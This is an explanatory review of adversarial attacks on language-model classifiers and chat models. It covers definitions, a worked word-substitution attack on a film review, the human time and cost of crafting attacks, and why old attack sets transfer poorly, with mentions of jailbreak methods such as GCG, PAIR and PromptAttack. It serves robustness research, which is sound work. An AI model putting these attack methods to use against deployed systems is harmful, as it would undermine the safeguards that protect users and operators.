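# The cost of hand-crafted, per-example adversarial attacks in language model robustness research, and the alternatives

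## What is a sample-specific adversarial attack?

An adversarial attack deliberately changes an input so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, while the correct answer stays the same. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example and the change itself a perturbation. The idea came from computer vision. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that image classifiers mislabelled, with high probability, images that had been altered too slightly to affect human judgement. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) credit Jia and Liang with the first such attack on neural networks for text. Researchers have since used adversarial examples to measure robustness, which is how well a model's behaviour holds up when its input changes, and as extra training data to help models resist attack.

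An attack is sample-specific when its perturbation is made for one input, such as a film review. The next review needs a new perturbation. If people write the perturbations by hand, they have to repeat the work for every text, and often for every model.

### The definition, and why text makes it awkward

Take a classifier f, an input text x and its correct label y, and suppose the classifier gets x right, so that f(x) = y. Let A(x) be the set of texts into which the attacker may turn x. A text x′ is an adversarial example for x if

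x′ ∈ A(x), f(x′) ≠ y, and the correct label of x′ is still y.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack must make the model predict one particular wrong label, which is harder unless there are only two labels, because then the two goals are the same.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) splits the definition into a goal, which is whether the model has erred in the desired way, and a list of yes-or-no constraints on the pair x and x′. This split shows that A(x) depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs good grammar, but someone sharing an illegal copy of a document doesn't need to hide the alterations, because the readers know about them and don't mind.

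For images, A(x) has a standard form: every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is small. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel. This bound does two jobs. It marks out where to search, and it more or less takes care of the correct label, since nobody would relabel a picture of a cat over changes that small. The search is cheap as well. The fast gradient sign method, an early image attack, works out for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value increases the model's error J, then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

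x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

That takes one gradient calculation, and the result is still an image.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one with a vector, called an embedding, from a finite table. An attacker can compute a gradient with respect to these vectors, but a small step away from the vector for "good" leads to a point that matches no token. Rounding to the nearest entry in the table may return "good" again, or a neighbour in a different direction from the step. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, conclude that there is no systematic way to guarantee that an edit to the text increases the model's error. Attackers therefore mostly try out replacements. With n candidates for each of m words, a text has (n + 1)^m versions, or about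 7 × 10²⁰ for a twenty-word review with ten candidates per word. Search algorithms test only a small fraction of these. The difficulty remains with larger models, and Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, cites the discrete token space as a reason the framework from vision does not carry over directly.

Text also has no equivalent of an invisible change to an image. Morris and colleagues point out that two different sentences are never indistinguishable, and a tiny edit can reverse the meaning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of deleting one "not", which flips the sentiment of a sentence, whereas changing a single pixel doesn't turn a cat into another animal. Keeping edits below some size ε therefore doesn't guarantee that the label stays correct, so a person or a program has to check it. This requirement is called validity. A valid perturbation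 must at least preserve the label, and many studies also require it to preserve meaning, be grammatical and look natural. A perturbation can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Morris and colleagues observe that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern from early modern English.

### One review, worked through

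Suppose a sentiment classifier receives this review: "The plot drags, but the two leads make it a pleasure to watch." A reader would call it positive. An attacker could change the text at several levels.

| What changes | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | "pleasure" becomes "plaesure" | Readers see the typo, and a spelling checker may undo it |
| Words | "pleasure" becomes "treat" | The substitute may mean something else in this context |
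| The sentence | "Thanks to its two leads, this slow film is a pleasure to watch." | The paraphrase may lose or add a claim |
| Added text | "I saw it on a Tuesday." follows the review | The addition may bear on the correct answer |

The word-level attack might go as follows, with made-up numbers. The classifier gives the original review a 91% probability of being positive. The attacker deletes each of the thirteen words in turn and sends every shortened version to the classifier. Deleting "pleasure" lowers the probability the most, to 55%, so the attacker replaces that word. Substituting "delight" gives 89%, "joy" gives 86%, and "treat" gives 44%, which changes the predicted label to negative. The attack has succeeded, because a reader would still call "the two leads make it a treat to watch" positive. "Chore" would also have changed the label, by a much larger margin, but the classifier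 would have been right because a reader would then call the review negative too.

This attacker had black-box access, meaning access to the model's outputs only. Some black-box services return less information than others, and this attacker needed probabilities to rank the words. If the service had returned only "positive" or "negative", the attacker could not have told which deletion had the largest effect unless one of them flipped the label. White-box access includes the model's weights and gradients, so the attacker can use the gradient to estimate the effect of each edit without trying it. *HotFlip* (2017) describes an attack of this type that changes single characters.

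Each call to the target model is a query, and the example used seventeen: one for the original, thirteen for the deletions, and three for the substitutes. A person might have guessed "pleasure" at a glance and needed only four or five. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) reports a pilot on film reviews in which people used fewer queries than an automated attack but put in more effort. The two authors were their own test subjects, so the pilot is suggestive at best, but it does show why a query count is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) makes a related objection to fixed query budgets, which treat all attacks as if they used equal resources. It proposes counting arithmetic operations instead, though this still leaves out human effort.

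### What counts as success

Researchers usually report an attack's effectiveness as the attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack produces the intended error. If an attacker tries 1,000 correctly classified reviews and finds an adversarial example for 800 of them, the rate is 80%. How informative the rate is depends on how strictly the researchers checked that the adversarial examples were valid.

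Morris and colleagues tested whether two automated attacks that swap words for synonyms, TextFooler and a genetic algorithm, preserve the meaning of a passage. They asked people whether the meaning was preserved, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70. The researchers then kept TextFooler's search procedure but tightened its rules on similarity and grammar until the output satisfied human judges better. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of the original successes depended on substitutions that the stricter rules forbid.

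An automated attack is prone to changing the opinion in the text, because the easiest way to make a sentiment classifier predict "negative" is to write something negative. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) reports that a text generator trained to fool a classifier tended to produce text that strongly expressed the opposite sentiment. The remedy was to train the generator to make the classifier only slightly wrong, for instance 60% positive and 40% negative instead of 100% and 0%, to reduce the incentive to change the opinion.

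The definition is looser for a large language model that answers in free text. A common test is whether some wording gets the model to comply with a request it should refuse, which is called a jailbreak. Rando and colleagues argue that because this failure does not depend on the original input, researchers almost always leave A(x) unbounded, so any input is allowed. A human or another model then has to check the output, rather than the input, to judge whether the reply was a failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a success rate computed from the best of many sampled replies measures something different from one computed from a single reply, and that rates from judges with different criteria cannot be sensibly compared. If two attacks were scored in such different ways, the one with a 65% success rate may not be better than the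 one with 40%.

### Where the labour goes

The review example involved two kinds of work, and a third appears as soon as the target changes.

Finding the change is the obvious one. Somebody has to pick the word and hit on "treat", or write the code that does.

The need to check validity is easy to overlook, partly because it remains even when attacks are automated. Jia and Liang attacked reading-comprehension systems by adding a sentence to the end of a paragraph that resembled the question but didn't contradict the correct answer. The attack fooled all sixteen models they tested, but *Adversarial Examples* (2017), another survey, notes that people had to correct errors in the added sentences. You and Lowd reproduce a case in which an automated attack on a film review changed "a bad sign" to "a good sign". This changed the classifier's answer, but it might well have changed a careful reader's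 answer too.

The remaining work is adapting the method to a new model or defence. In the project described in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), hired writers did all three kinds of work. They typed passages into a web page that showed the score of a classifier for injurious text, and could submit a passage only if the score fell below 0.05 and they believed the passage was injurious. Partway through, the researchers replaced the target with a model trained on some of the passages already collected, to get more varied examples. The writers could then no longer rely on the tricks that the new model had learned to catch.

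The work of finding and checking attacks grows with the number of texts. The work of adapting them grows with the number of models and defences, and can require finding new ones. Once a reader has confirmed that the altered review is positive, nobody needs to check it again for a new classifier, because the correct label of x′ does not depend on f.

### Two distinctions that get run together

Adversarial attacks differ in whether a person finds the perturbation (a hand-made attack) or a program does (an automated attack). They also differ in whether they look for a new perturbation for each input x (a sample-specific attack) or use one perturbation, often a short token sequence called a trigger, on many inputs (a universal attack).

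Both sample-specific and universal attacks can be made by hand or by a program. The hired writers above worked by hand on one passage at a time. The genetic algorithm from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) starts a new search for every film review. It chooses its substitutions automatically, though people still checked the labels of its output. A person can make a universal attack by writing one instruction and pasting it after every prompt. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) uses a program to find a universal perturbation. The method applies one shift to the whole table of embeddings, then replaces a token in each input with its new nearest neighbour.

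That last method is a borderline case, because it applies the same shift to every input but the visible edit varies with the words in the sentence. One of its published examples changes "the bears sniffed" to "a bears sniffed", on a task where the model must judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. The model's prediction changed from acceptable to unacceptable, but this is not an attack by the definition above, because the new sentence is unacceptable. The paper acknowledges that its altered sentences are unlikely to be good English.

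It can be just as hard to classify an attack as hand-made or automated, because some methods combine the two. An early white-box method, TextFool, used gradients to find the phrases that mattered most to a classifier, but according to Zhang and colleagues, people then made the insertions and changes by hand. You and Lowd's interface runs an automated attack, shows the person its candidate words and lets them choose one or type something better.

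### The bottleneck claim

Researchers have complained about the labour of crafting attacks by hand almost since adversarial research on text began. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues listed automation among the open problems. Attacks that used the model's gradients could be automated, they wrote, but most others depended on people. Jia and Liang had chosen their distracting text by hand, and many researchers followed their lead. The survey concluded that "these manual works are time-consuming and impractical".

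Six years later, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *SALMAN* that existing robustness methods typically rely on "labor-intensive, sample-specific adversarial designs". They added that designing adversarial inputs is still slow for models of any size, particularly with large datasets.

The survey objects to crafting attacks by hand, whereas Cheng and colleagues combine handwork and sample-specificity in one phrase. Yet the earlier research they cite includes TextFooler, which finds adversarial examples automatically. For such attacks, "labor-intensive" must refer to other work, such as designing the attack or checking its output, but they don't specify which. Neither passage quantifies the labor.

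## How much human work does one adversarial example take?

Few researchers have timed people attacking a language model. Published averages range from under five minutes to well over an hour per example. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in the task and in which attempts the researchers counted. The timings date from 2019 to 2022 and involve classifiers far smaller than current language models, so they are a poor guide to the hours an expert now needs against a leading system.

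### Hiding an injury in a story

The most careful timing comes from *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, a Redwood Research project that hired writers to describe injuries in ways a classifier would miss. A language model proposes a fourth sentence to follow three sentences of fiction, and the classifier rejects that sentence if it seems to describe someone being injured. Injury includes illness, death, and any harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

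Some of the passages that fooled the classifier only imply the injury. In one, a friend points at the narrator's hand, the narrator insists on being fine, and the friend replies that the hand is the only one.

After the first round of attacks, the researchers added a tool to the writers' web page. It highlighted the tokens with the most influence on the score, measured by the size of the gradient at each token's embedding. Clicking a token opened a menu of replacements that were plausible in that spot according to another language model, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The tool did part of the search, but the writer still had to judge whether the passage described an injury and could rewrite any of it by hand.

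The team timed contractors with and without the tool. The targets were the original classifier and the final one, which had gone through three rounds of adversarial training on the attacks collected so far. These are the mean times per adversarial example, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Target | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
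| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The tool cut the time per example by about a third against the original classifier and by about two fifths against the final one. Adversarial training more than offset this, since writers with the tool took longer against the final classifier than writers without it took against the original. Without the tool, the time per example rose by a factor of 2.2 (interval 1.5 to 3.5) between the original classifier and the final one. The 44-minute figure is the least certain of the four.

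There are good reasons to trust the tool-assisted times. Contractors clocked in and out, and the page clocked them out after five minutes without activity. The researchers divided all the time spent on rewriting by the number of successes, so the times include failed attempts. They also assigned each contractor a classifier at random each day without revealing which one. A passage counted as a success only if its score fell below roughly 0.2%, compared with 5% when the team was collecting training data, so the work would presumably have gone faster with the looser limit.

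These minutes don't include checking. Two other contractors labelled each rewrite, and a third settled disagreements. The first two disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial passages, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially when attacking the more robust classifiers, and these are the cases readers disagree about.

At 20 minutes each, 1,000 examples would take one person 333 hours, or a little over eight 40-hour weeks. At 44 minutes each, they would take 733 hours, or about 18 weeks. The cost in money is unknown because Redwood hired its labellers through a third party and had no access to their hourly pay rates.

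The labour made the classifier harder to attack but did not measurably change its performance on ordinary stories. In a test with 2,447 injurious continuations, the original and final classifiers each missed two.

### Stretching 1,492 examples into 12,514

The team also used GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, to get more examples with less human work. They showed it several sample paraphrases and asked it to rewrite each handwritten passage with new names and details, while keeping the key events and, above all, any hint of injury in the last sentence. They discarded every paraphrase that the classifier caught and continued until five to ten paraphrases of each passage had got past it. This turned 1,492 handwritten training passages into 12,514 paraphrases, about eight for each passage.

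The gain from paraphrasing was smaller than the raw counts suggest. Human labellers found an injury in 46% of the handwritten passages and 21% of the paraphrases, which makes roughly 690 valid examples by hand and 2,600 by paraphrase, less than four times as many. Even the handwritten share was low, given that the writers were supposed to submit only passages they believed injurious. The filter is probably one reason the share was lower for paraphrases. It keeps any paraphrase that gets past the classifier, whether the classifier erred or GPT-3 dropped the injury. Only a reader could tell these cases apart, and the team had people label all 12,514 paraphrases. Paraphrasing therefore replaced the work of finding new examples with a larger amount of checking.

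The researchers tried to replace the writers with a language model trained to produce the attacks. No program could determine whether a passage described an injury, so they rewarded the model for passages on which two classifiers disagreed. The team wanted descriptions of injuries that a classifier had missed, but the model often found harmless passages that one classifier had wrongly flagged. Its output also lacked variety. The team did not pursue the idea far enough to measure its performance.

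### Changing reviews one word at a time

Redwood's writers could change anything in a passage. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave people a narrower task. They recruited 43 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave each four film reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add, delete or rephrase anything. A web page coloured each word by its influence on a sentiment classifier and showed the classifier's new prediction after every round of changes.

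Before the main task, the workers practised on easier ones. They fooled the classifier 80% of the time when they could write a misleading review from scratch, and 86% of the time when they swapped words in existing reviews without regard to meaning or grammar. When they had to preserve both, the rate fell to 48.8% of 170 reviews. The researchers dropped two submissions because of technical errors. Academics with experience in language processing did worse than the crowdworkers.

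A separate group of people then rated the altered reviews and judged that only 58% of the successes had kept the original sentiment. So a little over a quarter of all attempts produced a valid adversarial example.

The four-review task took 111.29 minutes on average. The paper gives no time per example, but one can work it out. If t is the time per review, s the share of reviews on which the worker flips the label, and v the share of flips that remain valid, then

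time per valid example = t / (s × v).

Here t is 111.29 / 4, or about 28 minutes. Dividing t by s = 0.488 gives 57 minutes per flipped label, and dividing that by v = 0.58 gives 98 minutes per valid flip.

The mean of 98 minutes is probably too high an estimate of working time. The standard deviation was larger than the mean, at 119.77 minutes, and since no time can be negative, some very long sessions must have pulled the mean up. Some of that time may have been idle, as the paper mentions no rule like Redwood's for stopping the clock. The researchers had expected workers to finish in under an hour.

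Participants also had to submit at least 15 rounds of substitutions per review, even if the label flipped early. Successful attacks that kept the sentiment needed 10.9 rounds on average. If every round took equally long, at 28 minutes for 15 rounds, those attacks would have taken about 20 minutes, close to Redwood's figure for the original classifier. The agreement may be a coincidence, and the 20 minutes exclude time spent on failed attempts.

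Each worker received $12.40. If all of that paid for the four final reviews and none for the practice, it comes to about $3.10 per review and $11 per valid example. Checking the texts cost much less than finding the examples, at least in money. Raters earned £1.50 for judging 30 texts, or five pence per judgement, and three or four people judged each text.

### Many minutes, few queries

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues stress how efficient people are. They ran four automated word-swapping attacks on the same 170 reviews: TextFooler, the genetic algorithm, BAE (which takes its substitutes from a language model) and SememePSO (which moves a swarm of candidate texts towards an error).

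| Attacker | Labels flipped | Flips that kept the sentiment | Mean queries per valid flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The most efficient algorithm used about 27 times as many queries as people did, and the least efficient used about 13,000 times as many. Human work is slow but needs few queries, which matters to an attacker if the target's owner charges for each call or blocks users who make too many.

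The query count makes people look somewhat more efficient than they were, because it leaves out the queries used to colour the words. The page chose the colours by testing the effect of removing each word, which takes about 200 queries for a 200-word review before the worker starts. The comparison of success rates is unfair to people, as the researchers point out, because nobody can ask a person to try thousands of versions of one review.

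The table also shows TextFooler far ahead of people on valid flips, but the test is lenient because it only requires the overall sentiment to stay the same. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest", and the raters still gave the review the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest was so hostile. TextFooler had done much worse when Morris and colleagues asked their judges about meaning. The 2021 study found no significant difference in naturalness between people's successful examples and those of any algorithm.

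Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) returned to the same data in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* to find out how people manage with so few queries. They compared the words each attacker removed with their replacements.

People relied less on rare words. The word they removed was typically about 1.8 times as common as its replacement, compared with about 12 times for TextFooler. Algorithms favour swaps like replacing "annoying" with "galling". People's substitutes were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of every algorithm except the genetic one. Sentiment words made up a slightly larger share of the words people replaced (23%) than of those the algorithms replaced (17% to 22%).

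Other habits helped less. People preferred to change words near the beginning and end of a review, but those changes affected the classifier no more than changes in the middle. They barely used the colours to decide which word to replace first, although attacks that replaced more influential words succeeded somewhat more often, with a correlation of 0.26.

The effect of each round on the classifier's confidence dropped sharply after about the sixth round. Many of the 15 compulsory rounds therefore took up workers' time but achieved little, and a study that let people stop when they liked might report much lower times. The study used only one set of film reviews and 43 people, and did not record their command of English or their experience with such tasks.

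### The large collections

Researchers have also paid people to produce attacks in bulk, usually without publishing the cost. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) combined a program with human editing. The program used about 50 handwritten rules to turn a question into a misleading statement. For instance, it turned a question about the ABC division that handles domestic television distribution into a sentence about an NBC division that handles foreign distribution. Five crowdworkers independently edited each sentence, and three more removed any result that was ungrammatical or conflicted with the correct answer.

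A program drafted Jia and Liang's adversarial text using rules that people supplied, and people then corrected the drafts, although Zhang and colleagues' survey treats the text as chosen by hand. The corrections alone could require up to 5,000 edits for the 1,000 test questions. Jia and Liang don't report how many workers they used, how long the work took or what it paid. They mention the "prohibitive cost" of running their attacks on the whole training set, but that remark also covers a fully automated attack, so it isn't only about wages. To produce training data, they skipped the crowdworkers and used the program's uncorrected sentences.

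*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gives the best record of how the human work grows as models improve. Its task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a passage of text. Each crowdworker received a passage and a label and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each try and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people checked each statement that fooled the model, and a third broke ties. Between rounds, the researchers trained stronger models, partly on the examples they had just collected.

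| Round | Examples that were verified model errors | Mean tries | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds | 125 seconds |
| 2 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds | 189 seconds |
| 3 | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 seconds | 157 seconds |
| All | 9.5% | 5.7 | 283 seconds | 156 seconds |

The third round looks slightly easier than the second because the researchers added passages from news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in the earlier rounds, workers needed an average of 7.4 tries and 337 seconds per example, so the number of tries kept rising but the time did not.

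Even the slowest round averaged under six minutes, far less than Redwood's 20. This may be partly because these workers had no original text to preserve. They wrote their own short statements, which are not perturbations in the sense defined earlier, and any wrong prediction counted as a success. Workers in the film-review study also fooled the classifier far more often before they had to preserve meaning and grammar. Preserving a given text may therefore take more work than fooling the model, but the studies used different models and tasks, and none tested this directly.

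Nie and colleagues raised the pay with each round and added a bonus for verified errors, but did not publish the amounts or the number of workers. They later told Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues that each *Adversarial NLI* example cost about $1.00 to write and validate. That figure appears in *Dynabench* (2021), which presents a web platform where people keep writing examples against successive models. Examples cost $0.50 in SNLI and $0.64 in MultiNLI, two conventional datasets for the same task whose writers did not have to fool a model.

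It is unclear whether the dollar paid for each example collected or only for each verified model error. If it paid for each example, a verified error cost about $10 at the 9.5% verified error rate Nie and colleagues report, or about $3 at the 33% Kiela and colleagues report for largely the same data. Kiela and colleagues expect the cost to rise from round to round as models become harder to fool.

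By 2021 the platform's four tasks had about 268,000 examples in total, including 36,406 for question answering, 19,975 for sentiment and 41,255 for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues give no prices for these three. The hate-speech examples probably cost more than usual, because the organisers hired and trained analysts for them instead of using crowdworkers. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a later question-answering project that gave writers a text generator to assist them, much as Redwood gave its writers a menu of words.

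The most detailed account of pay covers a looser kind of attack, with no original text and no correct label. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get AI assistants built by Anthropic to behave badly in conversation. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, while 17 recruited through Upwork earned $20 an hour. At the piece rates, each attempt cost $1.50 to $1.90, and the whole collection would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000 in wages. Workers could complete at least two sets an hour, so a conversation took about six minutes or less.

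These prices per attempt can't be converted into a price per success. The workers rated their own success on a scale from 0 to 4, with no set threshold for a successful attempt. Success also depended on the target, since the assistants trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger.

The work was also very unevenly divided. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, more than 600 each. Similarly, 25 of Redwood's more than 100 labellers supplied over 95% of the labels. Budgeting for such a project from the average output per worker would mean planning for too many people, because a few dozen practised people are likely to produce most of the output.

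## Why can hand-made examples not simply be reused?

An obvious way to save labour is to write the adversarial examples once and try them on every model. A simple cost model shows how much time that could save. Suppose a team attacks N inputs on each of M models, repeats the work for R rounds of defence and spends t minutes per example. The total time is

T = N × M × R × t.

With 1,000 inputs, five models, one round, and the 20 minutes per example that Redwood's writers needed against the original classifier, T is 100,000 minutes, or about 1,670 hours. That is 42 working weeks for one person. A second round, at the 44 minutes per example Redwood measured after adversarial training, would add about 3,670 hours.

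Reuse can take M and R out of the product. If every example fooled every model and survived every defence, the team would need only N × t, or 333 hours. Reuse can't remove N, because each input still needs its own perturbation. In practice, only some examples will transfer. If a share s of them fools each further model and the team rewrites the rest, one round takes

N × t × [1 + (M − 1)(1 − s)].

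That comes to 1,000 hours if half the examples transfer, and 1,333 hours if a quarter do.

### Examples picked for fooling one model

Hand-made examples usually enter a collection because they fooled a particular model, and this selection distorts later comparisons. Suppose two sentiment classifiers, A and B, are tested on the same 1,000 reviews, and each makes 100 errors, 50 of them in common. On a test set made of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although the two are equally accurate on the full set. On a test set made of B's errors, the ranking is reversed.

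*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports this effect in real test sets. The researchers used one language model at a time as an "adversary" to filter existing test examples, then ran 18 models on what remained. The filtered sets were harder, but they disproportionately lowered the scores of models derived from the adversary. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary, especially when the adversary was strong. Examples that people had written against a model showed signs of the same bias. Filtering also favoured examples whose labels annotators disagreed about, so some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable readings.

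A set of examples can also become less useful as a test once developers have seen it. Published examples may end up in a new model's training data, and the model may then get them right without handling similar changes any better. Developers can also deliberately defend against a published attack. In 2023, researchers showed that attacks developed on open models also worked on large proprietary ones, and some proprietary models were soon resistant to them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders can't tell whether those models became more robust in general or their developers had added something like a filter.

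Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, describe a model, R2D2, whose training gave it only narrow protection. Its developers trained it against GCG, an automated attack that searches for tokens that make the model begin its reply with a set phrase. R2D2 is also relatively resistant to other attacks that aim for a set phrase. It remains vulnerable to PAIR, an attack that relies much less on such a phrase and uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly.

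### Why old examples give only a lower bound

Schwinn and colleagues define a model's robustness on an input x by the largest change in output that any permitted perturbation can cause:

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), taken over all x′ in A(x),

where d measures the difference between two outputs. An attack tries some of the texts in A(x), so the largest change it finds is a lower bound on δ*(x). An upper bound requires a mathematical proof that no permitted text does worse, and such proofs are very hard to obtain for models as large as today's.

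For a classifier, this means that an old example that still works proves the input is vulnerable, but one that fails rules out only a single text. The twenty-word review considered earlier had about 7 × 10²⁰ versions, and any of the others might fool the new model. If the examples are valid, the success rate of a static attack set is therefore at most the share of its inputs that are vulnerable.

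An adaptive attack also gives a lower bound, but usually a closer one, because it keeps searching after a failure. Schwinn and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have broken more than 50 defences published at leading machine learning venues. Researchers who later tested twelve defences for language models also adapted their attacks to each one.

Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, apply this reasoning to two published attack sets. AdvGLUE contains examples made against BERT-type models, which are much smaller than GPT-3.5. AdvGLUE++ contains examples made against three open chat models. Testing GPT-3.5 on either set measures how well those attacks transfer to it. Xu and colleagues argue that this probably can't measure GPT-3.5's own robustness, and that running the original attacks on such a large model would take too much computation.

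Their alternative, PromptAttack, asks the target model to write the attack. The prompt contains the original text and its label, tells the model to keep the meaning while changing the classification, and suggests a kind of edit, such as adding a typo or paraphrasing the sentence. There are nine kinds of edit. The attack succeeds if any of the nine rewrites fools the model and passes an automatic filter for similarity to the original. A second version also shows the model five sample edits of each kind. These are the average success rates across six tests:

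| Attack | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 37.6% | 40.8% | 25.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 9.8% | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptAttack | 50.8% | 63.2% | 42.5% |
| PromptAttack with sample edits | 40.1% | 61.8% | 48.3% |

The old sets clearly missed many weaknesses, but the gap in success rates doesn't measure only how outdated they are. PromptAttack had nine attempts per input, and its best single kind of edit fooled GPT-3.5 only 17.0% of the time on average, less than AdvGLUE did. AdvGLUE++ may look weaker than it is because the researchers counted any example that changed more than 15% of the words as a failure. PromptAttack's filter also lets through some doubtful edits. One published example changes "really bad movies" to "really sad movies", which keeps the review negative but changes its meaning.

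Reuse did work in some of these results. Examples that GPT-3.5 generated to fool itself also fooled Llama2-7B 64.9% of the time and Llama2-13B 73.8% of the time. Both rates are higher than the Llama models achieved when they attacked themselves, so a strong attack made for another model can work better than a weaker one made for the target model.

Xu and colleagues are right that old sets of adversarial examples can badly understate how vulnerable a new model is, but the sets may still be useful for ranking models. GPT-3.5 ranks first for robustness and Llama2-13B last on all three of AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ and the basic PromptAttack. Adding sample edits to PromptAttack makes Llama2-7B look more robust than GPT-3.5. But PromptAttack has each model attack itself, so a low success rate can mean that the model is a bad attacker, and Xu and colleagues suspect that Llama2-7B made poor use of the samples.

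### The same attacks on 33 model versions

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) studied how well existing attacks work as developers replace their models. The journal version, published in March 2026, covers ten versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, thirteen of Meta's Llama and ten of Alibaba's Qwen. All are older than today's leading models.

The study has three parts. The first tests models on five classification tasks, using altered inputs from AdvGLUE and altered task instructions from PromptBench. The researchers reused these published sets mainly because querying GPT models for several weeks was expensive. The second part uses three automated methods to try to jailbreak each model. The third has each model choose between a correct answer and a false one written by a smaller language model.

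For classification, the researchers report both accuracy and the relative loss under attack:

relative loss = (accuracy on clean inputs − accuracy under attack) / accuracy on clean inputs.

Newer model versions were often no more robust than older ones, and some were worse. On altered sentences from film reviews, three earlier versions of GPT-4 lost between 26% and 29% of their accuracy, while the April 2024 version lost 46%. Qwen3-32B had a larger relative loss than its predecessors in 11 of 15 comparisons. It refused directly worded harmful requests more often than they did, but resisted the automated jailbreaks less well.

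The largest drop is harder to interpret. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 classified only 18.9% of unaltered film-review sentences correctly, compared with 87.4% for the version before it and 74.2% for the one after. With altered instructions, its accuracy fell to 3.8%, while the other two stayed at 43% or higher. Guessing would get about half of a two-label task right, so poor judgment of sentiment can't alone explain the 18.9%. Liu and colleagues found that this version often ignored the required answer format, which is a real fault but a different one from being fooled by an attack.

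The same version resisted jailbreaks best of the three. Liu and colleagues suspected that safety measures had harmed its other abilities, and tried to reproduce the effect by training a small Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples. Its refusal rate under PAIR rose from 17% to 86%, while its accuracy on the film-review task fell from 84% to 52%. The experiment shows that an update can make a model more robust to one kind of attack and worse at another task, although a result from one small model can't establish what happened inside GPT-3.5.

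The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from late January 2024. Between 12 and 19 February, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell on three tasks and rose on another. According to its release notes, OpenAI pointed the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" to a newer version on 16 February, which explains the timing. Anyone using that name would have seen their results change without changing anything themselves. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed over the test period.

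Because the classification examples were fixed, a worse score is more informative than a better one: it shows that the model has a new problem, even if only with formatting. A better score could mean that the model is more robust, that the old examples no longer target its weaknesses, or that it trained on them. Liu and colleagues thought overlap between the training data and their test sets was unlikely, but they couldn't rule it out because OpenAI and Meta don't publish their training data.

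The old examples still worked, however. The film-review sentences in AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark, reduced the accuracy of all three versions of GPT-4o by about 30%.

### The case for fixed sets

Rerunning a static attack set takes about one query per example and no new writing. It also keeps the attack constant while the model changes. With an adaptive attack, a higher success rate on one model may mean that the model is weaker or that the attacker tried harder.

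Schwinn and colleagues consider adaptive attacks crucial, but note that adapting an attack to a language model takes considerable human effort. They doubt that many outside researchers will have the money or incentive to do it. They recommend public leaderboards and shared test frameworks, which helped researchers compare defences for image classifiers. They also want academics to work on open models that others can download and retest. For proprietary models, they suggest that companies keep fixed versions available to researchers for a guaranteed period.

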